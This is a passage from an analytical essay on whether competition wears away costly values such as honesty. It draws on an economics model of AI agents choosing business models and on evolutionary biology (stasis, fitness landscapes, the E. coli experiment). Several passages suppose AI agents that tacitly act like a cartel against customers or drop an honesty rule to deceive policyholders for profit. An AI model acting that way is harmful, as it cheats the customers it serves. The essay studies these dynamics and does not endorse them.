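*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) bears on whether software would have the same problem. It uses mathematics, with no experiments on real AI systems, to analyze a market in which every firm lets its own AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a catalog of possibly trillions of business models. In every period, it forecasts the profit from each one over a fixed number of periods ahead, picks the one with the highest forecast, observes the outcome and revises its forecasts.

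Neshenko and Ryall prove that such a market almost certainly comes arbitrarily close to a self-confirming equilibrium. There, each agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts are correct about everything that actually happens. Its forecasts about options it never tries can be badly wrong, and nothing happens to correct them. A self-confirming equilibrium can therefore be far from a competitive equilibrium, and an agent might not know that it could gain a great deal by changing what it does.

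Their main example has two firms that each choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Both firms start by producing 22.5 units, so the price is 55 and each earns 45 × 22.5, or about 1,013. If one firm raised its output to 30 while the other stayed at 22.5, the price would fall to 47.5 and the firm that expanded would earn 37.5 × 30, or 1,125.

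Neither agent tries this. Each begins with the belief that producing 30 would earn 778 and that producing 22.5 would earn 837, so it chooses 22.5. Profits turn out higher than it expected, and its forecast for that option rises. Its forecast for 30 units stays at 778 forever. (In the full version, agents see the price with some random error, which changes the numbers slightly but not the result.)

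The trap benefits the firms and hurts their customers. If both agents discovered the truth and raised their output to 30, the price would drop to 40 and each firm would earn only 900. The agents behave like a cartel without any agreement or threats, because their ignorance limits competition.

The proof relies on five assumptions:

- There is a finite number of firms, business models and possible outcomes.
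- The probability of each outcome, given what all the firms do, never changes.
- Each agent observes its own choices and their outcomes, but not what other choices would have led to.
- Each agent begins with a finite list of theories about how its choices lead to outcomes. It gives every theory some probability, and the true one is on the list.
- Each agent revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and picks whatever it expects to earn most over its planning horizon.

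The fourth assumption matters most. Bayes' rule shifts probability toward theories that predict what the agent sees, and since the true theory is among those the agent considers, its forecasts about the actions it actually takes become accurate. But if two theories make the same predictions about producing 22.5 units and different predictions about producing 30, an agent that always produces 22.5 never gets evidence about which theory is right.

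Assuming that the true theory is on the agent's list also favors AI. A real agent's list might not include it, and then even its forecasts about familiar options could stay wrong. The second assumption, that conditions stay the same, is the least realistic. Costs, customers and laws change, and a change could make the agent's accurate forecasts wrong and push it to try something new. Polaroid's managers eventually got that kind of evidence, but too late to use it.

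The theorem proves that the agents settle down, but not that they leave better options untested. The production example shows only that this can happen, and how often it would happen depends on the beliefs the agents start with. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the agents take to settle down, although Neshenko and Ryall expect it to be quick.

They also consider a human manager who can add a new business model to the catalog. They assume that people can sense when something is missing from the list and that present AI cannot, but they leave open how long this will remain true. Some of their evidence is several years old, including 2023 results on abstract puzzles, and AI has improved greatly since then. An agent that could extend its own catalog would not need the manager, but it would still have to decide, as the manager does, whether looking for something new is worth the effort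 when business is good.

In an invented example of that decision, a company is worth $100 million if it carries on as before. Searching for a better model costs $3 million and has an even chance of success. Success would bring savings worth $40 million, but only after two years of upheaval, and money is worth 5 percent less for each year it is delayed. The company would then have an 80 percent chance of keeping the savings and a 20 percent chance of setting off a price war and losing $40 million instead. By Neshenko and Ryall's formula, the expected benefit is about $10.8 million and the expected cost, including profits lost during the upheaval, is $7.9 million, so the company should search. If the same company were worth $200 million, the expected cost would rise to $12.8 million and it should not search.

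The formula implies that success makes a company less willing to look for something better. But it sets the company's earnings during the upheaval to zero. A company that tried the new model in one city while carrying on as before elsewhere would give up far less income, so it would have much less reason to keep a profitable routine unchanged.

### Simulation, cheap experiments and pooled data

The two producers could use simulation to find a more profitable output immediately if they knew how the price depends on output. An agent that makes 22.5 units and sees a price of 55 could work out that its rival also makes 22.5, and then calculate that producing 30 would earn it 1,125. The agents in the example miss this because they keep a separate forecast for each option, so they learn nothing about one option from trying another.

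A simulation can mislead because it depends on somebody's beliefs about things nobody has tried. Producing 30 units pays only if the price stays above 43.75. In reality each extra unit lowers the price by 1, but an agent that has always made 22.5 units has never seen how the price responds. If it simulates a fall of more than 1.5 per unit, it will conclude that it should keep making 22.5, however many times it runs the simulation. Polaroid's managers could likewise have simulated the camera market in great detail and still assumed that every customer would buy film.

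Experiments don't have this weakness, and AI agents could run them very cheaply. Suppose an agent earns 100 per period and thinks an untried option has a 10 percent chance of earning 150 and will otherwise earn 80. Trying it for one period costs 13 on average but brings a 10 percent chance of earning an extra 50 in every later period, so the trial is worthwhile if the agent plans at least three periods beyond it. An agent that puts the chance at one in a thousand would have to plan about 400 periods ahead. If it could learn just as much by trying the option on 1 percent of its customers, the trial would cost a hundredth as much, and the agent would need to plan only about four periods ahead.

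Cheap trials would therefore remove many of the traps in the model, where a firm can run only one business model at a time. The remaining traps would involve choices that a company cannot make on a small scale. A producer that raises its output by 1 percent barely moves the price and learns little about how its rivals would respond to a large increase. A company also can't build a reputation with 1 percent of the public. Testing every entry in a catalog of a trillion would take 2.7 million years at a thousand trials a day, so the agent still needs beliefs about where to look.

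*Can AI Do Strategy?* argues that companies will hand decisions to AI first where goals are clear, feedback is frequent and mistakes do limited damage. Experiments are also quickest and least risky in those areas. If the argument is right, early AI strategists will mostly work where self-confirming mistakes are easiest to correct, and their record there may be a poor guide to how they would handle a decision like Polaroid's.

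Pooling data helps when firms have tried different things. An AI company that served a thousand insurers could see the results of every sales method any of them used, and an agent with access to those results would no longer learn only from its own choices. Work by Kumar and colleagues, described in the same journal introduction, gives some idea of the benefit. Models trained on a long record of company takeovers predicted the stock market's reaction better than human decision makers did.

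In the production example, though, pooling data would not help, because both firms make 22.5 units and neither has data on 30. Firms that use the same AI model may start with the same beliefs and make the same choices, so a shared supplier could increase the amount of data while reducing its variety. Uncertain imitability is also a problem with pooled records. If the fastest-growing insurers differ from the rest in twenty ways, the records alone may not show which difference made them grow faster. The supplier could solve this by assigning methods to insurers at random, if they agreed. Firms often prefer to keep their results secret, and competition law may stop rivals from sharing data on prices.

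A mistaken belief can protect a value that puts its holder at a disadvantage. Suppose the insurer's owners keep their rule against deception partly because they wrongly believe that deceived customers would leave. Dropping the rule is a simple change, and the company could discover the mistake by trying it on 1 percent of its customers next week. AI tools are good at correcting this kind of mistake, but much worse at finding a wholly new way to run an insurance company.

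A short trial can also mislead in the other direction, because it would end long before most deceived customers found out. If their anger eventually costs the company more than the deception earned, the honesty rule was profitable, and an agent that trusted the trial would drop it by mistake.

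## Why organisms lag behind what selection favors

Natural selection does not depend on anyone recognizing a better design, so mistaken managers and uncooperative employees cannot explain why organisms change slowly. If heavier sheep survive the winter more often and pass on their genes, the flock should become heavier. Yet wild populations often stay much the same for decades, and fossil lineages for millions of years, while selection appears to favor change.

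### The paradox of stasis

Biologists speak of a "paradox of stasis" when a trait has heritable variation and selection seems to favor one direction, but the trait hardly changes. *Explaining stasis* (Merilä, Sheldon and Kruuk, 2001) points out that biologists have directly observed evolution in wild populations in remarkably few cases, although experiments and differences between populations suggest that it is common.

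Body mass is the usual example. Larger animals nearly always survive or breed better, and *Bigger Is Fitter?* (2017) gives an average heritability of 0.33 across 151 estimates. *Environmental Coupling of Selection and Heritability Limits Evolution* (Wilson, Pemberton and colleagues, 2006) cites literature in which the median strength of selection on a trait is 0.16, meaning that an animal one standard deviation above average has about 16 percent higher fitness. By the breeder's equation, a trait with both values would shift by 0.33 × 0.16, or about 0.05 standard deviations, per generation. It would take 19 generations to shift one standard deviation, which for human height is roughly 7 centimeters in five centuries.

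The prediction fails badly over longer periods. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* calculates that a trait would double in size in 770 generations if selection and heritable variation stayed constant at typical values. *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis* (Estes and Arnold, 2007) analyzed 2,639 measurements of change in wild and fossil populations, over intervals from one generation to 10 million. On average, each tenfold increase in time added only about a quarter of a standard deviation of change. A population might therefore change almost as much in a hundred generations as in a thousand.

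Something may prevent populations from responding to selection. Or they may respond well, but to selection that keeps changing direction or that differs from what biologists think they have measured.

### Constraint and linked traits

In 1985 the biologist John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias or limit that development imposes on the variants organisms produce. A winged horse, for example, would need a third pair of limbs. No horse embryo grows one, so selection has no winged horses to favor, however useful wings might be. Such a constraint undermines premise 2 of the equilibrium argument, that the more competitive variants exist or that someone can make them.

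Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned in 1979 against dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing a reason why selection favored each one. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches below a dome. Any dome set on round arches creates such spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the building around the mosaics. A trait can likewise exist as a by-product of something else, and it may remain even if it is useless or mildly harmful.

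Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold gave biologists a way to measure such links in 1983. Their equation extends the breeder's equation to several traits:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists the selection gradients, and each gradient is the effect of one trait on relative fitness when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation, with each trait's heritable variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. A covariance is positive if genes that increase one trait also tend to increase the other. For two traits, the equation becomes

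Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

In an invented population of rodents, trait 1 is adult weight in grams and trait 2 is the number of days a young animal needs to grow up. The heritable variance is 2 for weight and 1 for growing time, and their covariance is 1, because genes for a heavier body also delay maturity. Each extra gram raises fitness by 10 percent, so β₁ is 0.1. Each extra day of growing time lowers fitness by 20 percent, because winter kills animals that have not finished growing, so β₂ is −0.2.

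The change in weight is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0, so the population gets no heavier even though selection favors heavier animals and weight is heritable. Growing time changes by 1 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so it shortens by a tenth of a day per generation. A biologist who measured only weight would wrongly predict an increase of 0.2 grams per generation.

The block is temporary in this example. Once growing time reaches its best value, selection will hold it there, and weight can increase through genes that do not delay maturity. *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations* calls the response that remains when linked traits stay constant "conditional evolvability". With two traits, the remaining heritable variance is G₁₁ − G₁₂²/G₂₂, which is 2 − 1 = 1 here. Weight would rise by 0.1 grams per generation, half as fast as without the link. Only a perfect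 genetic correlation would stop weight from increasing permanently.

*A new explanation for unexpected evolution in body size* (Kruuk, 2017) describes snow voles in the Swiss Alps. Heavier voles survived better and weight was heritable, but the genetic component of weight declined. Genes for a larger body also lengthen development, and a juvenile that develops slowly may not finish before the first snow. Heavier juveniles appeared to do better partly because some were older when the researchers weighed them.

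Genetic links between traits probably cannot explain stasis over millions of years. Estes and Arnold note that most traits have plenty of heritable variation, that populations often respond quickly when conditions change, and that these links themselves evolve. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* (2026) lists cases in which wild populations adapted to toxic metals, new predators, drought or herbicides within 5 to 20 generations.

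Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, found that holding overall body size constant reduced the median trait's capacity to evolve by 43 percent in a subset of 25 tables of heritable variation from animal species. That reduction slows adaptation, but far too little to explain the slow change they found between fossil samples. A trait with moderate heritable variation, under moderate selection, could produce the median difference between samples in 29 generations, while the median time between samples was about 35,000 years. They acknowledge that the reduction might be much larger if every linked trait, not just size, could be held constant.

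### Soay sheep

On the Scottish island of Hirta, researchers have tagged and weighed wild Soay sheep since 1985. Heavier lambs survived their first months better in every year that Wilson and colleagues examined. Depending on the year, the survivors' average birth weight was 0.025 to 0.319 kilograms above the average for all lambs. Birth weight is heritable, mainly through genes that affect how well a mother nourishes her lamb. But average birth weight did not rise between 1985 and 2005. It fell by an estimated 16 grams a year, a trend that chance could easily produce.

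Wilson and colleagues found that selection on lambs' weight tended to be stronger when heritability was lower. In harsh years many small lambs died, but genes explained little of the variation in weight. In good years genes explained more of it, but lambs of nearly all sizes survived. The breeder's equation multiplies selection by heritability to predict the evolutionary response, so this pattern makes the response smaller than the averages would suggest. If selection and heritability were 0.1 and 0.3 one year and 0.3 and 0.1 the next, the response would be 0.03 each time, whereas multiplying the two averages would give 0.04.

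The measured effect was modest, however. Allowing for the pattern lowered the predicted response from 24 to 19 grams per generation (about 8 grams a year), so the lambs should still have gained about 160 grams over two decades. The pattern is also not universal. Husby, Visser and Kruuk (2011), in *Speeding Up Microevolution*, found the reverse in a wild bird population, where warm conditions increased both selection on the timing of breeding and the genetic variance in that timing.

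A trade-off could also cancel the benefits of size, but one measured in sheep removes only about a tenth of the advantage of being heavy. Heavy female lambs are more likely to conceive in their first autumn, at about six months old. *An early-life survival and reproductive trade-off shapes selection on body size* (Janeiro, Henshaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that a lamb of average weight has a 50 percent chance of surviving its first year if it does not become pregnant and a 24 percent chance if it does. Of 914 first-autumn pregnancies, only 36 produced offspring that lived until the following April. An extra kilogram of body mass still raised expected lifetime breeding success by 26 percent of the average, compared with 29 percent if one ignores the harm of early pregnancy.

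Some of the evolution that seems to be missing may have happened without showing in the animals' measured traits. *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* (Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues, 2022) used about 36,000 DNA markers to estimate each sheep's inherited tendency to be heavy as an adult. Adult weight fell by 67 grams a year over the study, while its genetic component rose by about 11 grams a year between 1990 and 2015. Milder winters and better grass growth may have lowered the average weight by allowing small sheep to survive that would once have died.

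A 2007 study reported this genetic increase, but a 2010 reanalysis that took full account of uncertainty could not distinguish it from no change. With ten more years of data, Hunter and colleagues find the increase again. They estimate a 2 to 6 percent probability, depending on the method, that random genetic drift explains it.

A trait may also stay the same because it isn't what causes the breeding success that accompanies it. Large female Atlantic salmon leave more offspring and size is heritable, but *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* reports no trend in size. A prediction based on how the genes for size varied with breeding success matched this result. The likely reason is that something in the environment, such as good feeding, makes some fish both larger and more fertile. The same could happen in markets. If companies with ruthless AI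 agents grow faster because they also have richer backers, we can learn little from their growth about how much scruples slow a company down.

In *Maternal effects do not resolve the paradox of stasis in birth weight*, Gauzere, Pemberton and colleagues (2022) tested whether the harm to red deer mothers from raising heavy calves cancels the benefit to the calves. They found that this does not explain why birth weight has not increased as selection would predict.

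Immigration seems to slow the genetic response to selection in great tits on the Dutch island of Vlieland. In *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change*, Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026) used 44 years of data to compare selection on the number of eggs with genetic change in the following year. They expected about 11 percent of the selection differential to become genetic change, but only 3 percent did. The figure rose to 8 percent when they left out newly arrived birds, though all these estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive. An earlier experiment on the island used eight years of artificial selection to reverse a genetic difference between two neighboring populations. The new difference disappeared within the next eight years, largely through immigration and with hardly any natural selection against it.

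### Moving targets

A population can adapt in every generation and still never reach what selection favors, because the favored value may keep moving. Suppose it moves by k each generation, and the population then closes a fraction r of the gap. If the gap just after one move is L, the gap just after the next is (1 − r)L + k. The gap stops changing when these are equal, which gives an adaptive lag of

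L = k/r

With k = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the lag settles at one unit, because a population that far behind moves 0.1 units per generation, as fast as its target. A population that starts with no lag is 0.65 units behind after ten generations and 0.9 after 22.

Estes and Arnold's equations show what determines r. They assume that fitness falls off on both sides of the favored value in a bell-shaped curve of width ω, and that the trait has variance σ² in the population. The pull toward the favored value is then the gap divided by ω² + σ². Multiplying by the heritable variance, h²σ², gives the change per generation, so

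r = h²σ²/(ω² + σ²)

If the trait is measured in standard deviations, σ² is 1, and a heritability of 0.4 with an ω² of 3 gives r = 0.1. A lag of one standard deviation would then reduce the population's average fitness by about 12 percent. With an ω² of 99, which Estes and Arnold call very weak selection, r is 0.004, and a target moving at the same speed would leave the population 25 standard deviations behind.

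A target cannot move in one direction at a constant speed forever, and Estes and Arnold found that a model with such a target fails to fit the data on most timescales. The formula is more useful for limited periods of steady change. Climate change may be producing such a period now, according to the biologist Christophe Pélabon. In Norwegian SciTech News' *Unlocking the secrets of evolution* (2024), he warns that conditions that used to fluctuate around stable values are now shifting mostly in one direction, and that it is uncertain how well species can keep up.

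The lag is the ratio of how fast the favored value moves to how fast the population closes the gap, so speeding up both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. If the favored value moves 0.1 units a year and a population closes a tenth of the gap each year, the lag is one unit. If both happen every month instead, the lag is still one unit. Faster adaptation therefore brings agents closer to competitive equilibrium only if adaptation speeds up by more than their environment does.

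For AI agents, many of those changes come from rivals. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely in software, and their length is the time skilled people need to do them. A developer that closed half of its gap to the leading models, measured in doublings, every 3.6 months would have k = 1 and r = 0.5. Its lag would settle at two doublings, so the leading models could handle tasks four times as long as its own models could. If AI helped everyone work twice as fast, the leaders would double and the developer would close half its gap every 1.8 months, so it would still be two doublings behind.

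But an agent that stays permanently behind its rivals in ability could still quickly lose a scruple that reduces its profits. The favored level of each trait moves at its own speed, and many of the things that determine whether honesty is profitable, such as laws and customers' habits, change at a human pace. Suppose the most profitable level of honesty shifts by 0.1 units a year while agents close a tenth of the gap every month. The monthly shift is then only 0.1/12 units, and the lag is about 0.08 units instead of one. If the most profitable level does not move at all, the gap shrinks by a tenth each month and falls to 1 percent of its original size in less than four years.

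### Selection that keeps changing direction

Estes and Arnold compared six models with their data, and the best fit was a model in which the favored trait value moves, but only within fixed limits. Under this model, a population can change quickly for a few generations without going far in the long run. Bird beaks could grow when most seeds are large and shrink when small seeds return, and still be the same size on average after a million years. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* describes a pattern in body size that partly fits this model. Body size changes rapidly over a handful of generations, then relatively slowly for more than a million years. Large bursts of divergence follow, so the limits are not permanent.

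The philosopher Jonathan Kaplan objects that the model describes a pattern without identifying the process behind it. In *The Paradox of Stasis and the Nature of Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (2008), he accepts that populations behave as if selection kept them within limits. But the model's fit to the data does not explain why those limits stay in place while climates, predators and food supplies change.

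Direct evidence on selection within populations is mixed. In *Solving the Paradox of Stasis* (2014), Haller and Hendry note that field studies rarely detect selection favoring intermediate trait values, but they suspect that such selection is common and hard to detect. A study of lizards by the biologist James Stroud points toward fluctuating selection instead. Georgia Tech reports that selection kept favoring different traits over short periods, and the effects canceled out in the long term.

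Bell (2010), in *Fluctuating selection*, argues that fluctuation also explains why many traits under strong selection remain highly heritable. Strong selection in one direction should use up heritable variation, but it need not do so if the direction keeps changing. Some of the apparent fluctuation may be chance, however. On Vlieland, Evans and colleagues found that outside the years of the experiment, selection on egg number varied no more from year to year than chance differences in survival and breeding would produce.

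Holstad and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence that heritable variation still matters over long periods. Their measure of this variation was evolvability, the percentage by which a trait would change in one generation under a standard amount of selection. Their data covered thousands of trait averages from living populations and species, and 589 fossil time series. Traits with higher evolvability had diverged more. Evolvability explained 30 percent of the variation in divergence among populations of the same species, 12 percent among species and 37 percent among the fossil series.

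Given Holstad and colleagues' figure of 29 generations, even traits with modest evolvability have had ample time to reach a fixed target, so this is not the evidence for constraint that it first appears to be. They also reject drift, because differences do not build up over time as they would under random change. They propose that favored values fluctuate quickly around a stable average. Traits with high evolvability follow these movements closely, while traits with low evolvability are still responding to one movement when the next begins.

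In their model, the variance of the population's average trait over time is

D = Vr/(r + a)

V is the variance of the favored value, r is the rate at which the population closes the gap, and a is the rate at which the favored value returns to its long-term average after a disturbance. If r and a are equal, the trait's variance is half that of the favored value. If r is a tenth of a, the trait's variance is only an eleventh of the favored value's, and the trait stays near the long-term average almost all the time. Doubling both rates changes neither D nor the lag in the simpler model.

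A slow response to fluctuating selection could preserve some honesty in the insurance market. Suppose the most profitable policy is to tell 80 percent of customers about the gaps in their cover when regulators are strict, and 40 percent when they are lax. Suppose also that enforcement switches every ten rounds of adaptation. If the agents close 1 percent of the gap between their current policy and the most profitable one each round, they end up informing between 59 and 61 percent of customers. If they close half of that gap each round, the share swings almost the whole way between 40 and 80 percent. The average is 60 percent in both cases, but the faster agents are much less honest when regulators are lax. Regulators would have to switch much more often to keep the faster agents near the average, and there is little reason to think they would.

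### Rapid evolution without growth

The paradox of stasis suggests that natural selection accomplishes little in most wild populations. Timothée Bonnet and colleagues tested this by studying fitness itself instead of a single trait such as weight. They used a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, which holds that selection raises a population's average fitness each generation by a proportion equal to the heritable variance in relative fitness. The theorem follows from the Price equation when the trait is fitness, because the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, and only the heritable part passes to offspring.

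*Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) uses the lifetime number of offspring of 249,430 birds and mammals in 19 populations. The heritable variance in fitness averaged 0.185, twice as high as in earlier work. The median was 0.10, so in half of the populations selection was tending to raise average fitness by at least 10 percent per generation. At that rate, fitness would double in a little over seven generations if nothing opposed it.

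The result also limits how fast any one trait can respond. The maximum, in standard deviations per generation, is the square root of the trait's heritability times the heritable variance in fitness. For a heritability of 0.3, this is √(0.3 × 0.185), or 0.24. Only about a tenth of the rates of change recorded in the wild exceed 0.03. Bonnet and colleagues give several reasons why traits might change so much less than the maximum. Environmental effects can hide genetic change, as they seem to have done in Soay sheep, and selection may be spread over so many traits that each one changes too little to detect.

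Estimates of heritable variance in fitness range from 0.003 to 0.497 across the 19 populations, and the evidence for it was clear in only about half of them. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) estimated it at close to zero in common terns, though with high uncertainty. Luck also matters a great deal. In the 19 populations, genes explained on average only about 3 percent of the differences in lifetime breeding success.

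None of the 19 populations grew as the theorem would predict if nothing else changed. Bonnet and colleagues infer that harmful mutations, immigration or worsening conditions canceled the gains. In the Price equation, the selection term was positive and the transmission term offset it.

Conditions get worse partly because competitors improve. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, explains how fitness can keep improving and yet stay constant. If every sheep on an island becomes better at finding grass but the amount of grass stays the same, the sheep raise no more lambs than before. A sheep without the improvement would do worse than its ancestors did, because its rivals now reach the grass first. AI agents competing for a fixed number of customers could likewise all improve without any of them gaining customers. Their stable market shares might look like a competitive equilibrium, although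 any agent could still gain by adapting faster than the others.

These findings suggest that many wild populations respond quickly to selection, but that changing conditions, immigration and shifts in the direction of selection keep the response from accumulating. This makes the paradox less puzzling, but also less reassuring for anyone who hopes that values will survive competition even when they put an agent at a disadvantage. If populations had stayed the same because they could not respond to selection, AI agents might be similarly unable to respond. The findings weaken premise 5 of the equilibrium argument, that there is time to reach equilibrium before conditions change, much more than they weaken the premises about variation and inheritance.

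A trait that has lasted for a million years has probably stayed close to what selection favored on average, so its survival is poor evidence that traits can resist steady selection. An honesty rule that loses an insurer sales every year is under steady pressure, unlike a beak that is too large in some years and too small in others. Fluctuating selection would protect the rule only if honesty were sometimes an advantage, and a link to another trait would protect it only if the insurer needed that trait and could not get it without the rule.

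## Lock-in and changes that pay only when made together

Even steady selection in an unchanging environment changes a population only if it can reach something better in small steps. An honest insurer might lose money from any one change to its business, even though making two changes together would raise its profits. It would keep its honesty rule as long as it changed one thing at a time. Unlike a firm in a self-confirming equilibrium, it could know that a better option exists and still have no profitable first step.

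### Fitness landscapes and local peaks

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to climbing in hilly country. Each place stands for a combination of genes, neighboring places differ by one mutation, and height stands for fitness. Biologists call this picture a fitness landscape. It later spread to the social sciences, as Gerrits and Marks (2014) describe in *The evolution of Wright's (1932) adaptive field*.

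Suppose the insurer earns most of its money from customers who renew every year. If it only drops the honesty rule, cheated customers leave and it loses 2 percent. If it keeps the rule but switches to one-off policies for travelers, it also loses 2 percent, because honest agents close fewer sales and there are no renewals to make up for them. If it does both, it gains 5 percent, because travelers rarely come back anyway.

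| | Yearly renewals | One-off sales |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 100 | 98 |
| Deceptive agents | 98 | 105 |

The honest insurer with yearly renewals is on a local peak. When companies make one change at a time, selection keeps it there, because a company that makes either change shrinks before it has tried the other. A planner who knew all four numbers would make both changes at once.

Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning that each change reverses whether the other helps or harms. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that if no change is exactly neutral, a landscape with more than one peak must contain at least one such pair. But a landscape can contain a great many such pairs and still have only one peak.

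Selection can also combine the two changes without a planner if the population is large enough. Suppose each change appears in one new copy in 10,000. Copies with only one of the changes are just 2 percent worse, so they die out slowly, and at any time about 1 percent of the population has one or the other. In each generation, about one copy in a million then acquires the second change. A new variant with a 5 percent advantage has roughly a 10 percent chance of spreading, so a population of a million would need about ten generations to produce a successful one, and a population of a thousand would need about ten thousand. Under these assumptions, a developer that runs millions of agent variants would find the combination far sooner than an industry of a few hundred insurers.

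In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues measured a real landscape by building every combination of five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that together greatly increase resistance to an antibiotic. The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them.

Larger landscapes can have many peaks and still be easy to climb. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* (2024) covers 17,765 variants of a short stretch of DNA to which a bacterial protein binds. The landscape has 2,092 peaks, and only 58 of them are higher than the natural sequence. Srivastava and colleagues point out that small studies can miss ways around a valley, because a mutation outside the study may open a path that rises at every step. The insurer might likewise find a third change, such as selling travel policies under a separate brand, that makes each step profitable.

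### Firms on rugged landscapes

The organization theorist Daniel Levinthal applied the idea to firms in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). In the paper's simulation, an organization is a list of features with two settings each. Each feature's contribution to performance depends on its own setting and the settings of K other features, and the computer draws these contributions at random. Organizations improve mainly by changing one feature at a time. Poor performers are more likely to fail, and new organizations replace them.

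If K is zero, each feature has one best setting whatever the others are, so the landscape has a single peak and every organization can climb it. If there are ten features and each depends on all the others, changing one redraws every feature's contribution at random. A form is a peak if it performs better than its ten neighbors. The probability of this is 1 in 11, so about 93 of the 1,024 possible forms are peaks. *Towards a general theory of adaptive walks on rugged landscapes*, by Kauffman and Levin (1987), works out the theory of this purely random case.

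Levinthal found that an organization's form at its founding has a lasting effect when the landscape has several peaks, because the starting point influences which peak the organization finds. Selection then changes how common each surviving form is. The lasting effect of the founding form offers another explanation for Stinchcombe's observation that organizations keep features of their founding period. It appears even though Levinthal's organizations accept any improvement they find and have no employees who fear change. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) also conclude that local adaptation leads to the nearest peak, which may be far from the best one.

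When Levinthal changed the environment in his model, organizations whose features depended strongly on one another failed at high rates. Those that survived had usually made a major reorientation. Organizations whose features were only loosely connected could survive through small adjustments, so their survival depended much less on reorientation.

The simulation does not show how rugged real business landscapes are, but some of the best direct evidence comes from steel. In *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997) studied 36 production lines that finish sheet steel. Lines that combined teamwork, incentive pay, training and flexible jobs were more productive than traditional lines, while adopting one of these practices alone had little or no effect. A manager who tried them one at a time could reasonably have concluded that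 none worked.

Selection may also remove firms that are searching for a higher peak. In *Myopia of Selection*, Levinthal and Posen (2007) argue that selection among firms makes systematic errors that depend on how the firms search. A company halfway through a broad redesign may perform worse than a rival making small improvements, and may go bankrupt before the redesign pays off. Evolution has a similar bias. In the simulations in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, mutation rates on rugged landscapes usually fell below the level that was best for the population in the long term, because most mutations are harmful when they occur.

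### The long-term *E. coli* experiment

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample that they can revive later.

The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported that one of the twelve populations began to feed on it after about 31,500 generations. The benefit was large, and descendants of the first citrate users came to dominate that population. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reported that none of the other eleven had evolved this ability after 30 years of the experiment.

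Blount and colleagues revived frozen ancestors of the successful population and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations had apparently made the final step easier. Leon and colleagues add that the population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided. A weak ability to use citrate is unlikely to spread while other lineages are improving faster in ordinary ways.

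The bacteria may not have passed through a less fit stage, because the earlier mutations may have been useful for other reasons. The experiment does show that a population can go decades without evolving a highly beneficial trait if the first steps toward it bring no special advantage, because the size of the eventual gain does not speed up those steps.

The second result concerns fitness. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) compared two descriptions of 50,000 generations of data. In one, fitness approaches a ceiling. In the other, it follows a power law, so gains keep getting smaller but never stop. The power law fitted much better. With fitness w measured relative to the ancestor and t in generations, it is

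w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested both models against later generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations. Average fitness rose by 5.1 percent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The model with a ceiling had predicted 1.3 percent, and the power law 3.9 percent.

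Lenski's bacterial populations had accurate inheritance and more time than any market has, yet they still had not reached equilibrium. Their environment was constant, so environmental change cannot explain this. Lenski and colleagues can reproduce the populations' fitness curve by assuming that lineages with different useful mutations slow one another's spread and that each mutation helps less in a fitter bacterium.

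But most of the improvement came early. By the formula, fitness was 46 percent above the ancestor's after 10,000 generations and 70 percent above it after 50,000. A population can also lose a trait long before it runs out of ways to improve. Cooper and colleagues found in 2001 that all twelve populations had lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar absent from their food, within 2,000 generations. The loss raised fitness by only 1 to 2 percent, but the mutation that causes it is unusually frequent. If a developer can delete an AI agent's scruple in an afternoon, losing that scruple is more like losing the ability to use ribose than like gaining the ability to use citrate.

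### Peaks that take too long to reach

The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev argued in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) that some populations will never reach any fitness peak in practice, even though every step they take is an improvement, because reaching one would take far too many steps.

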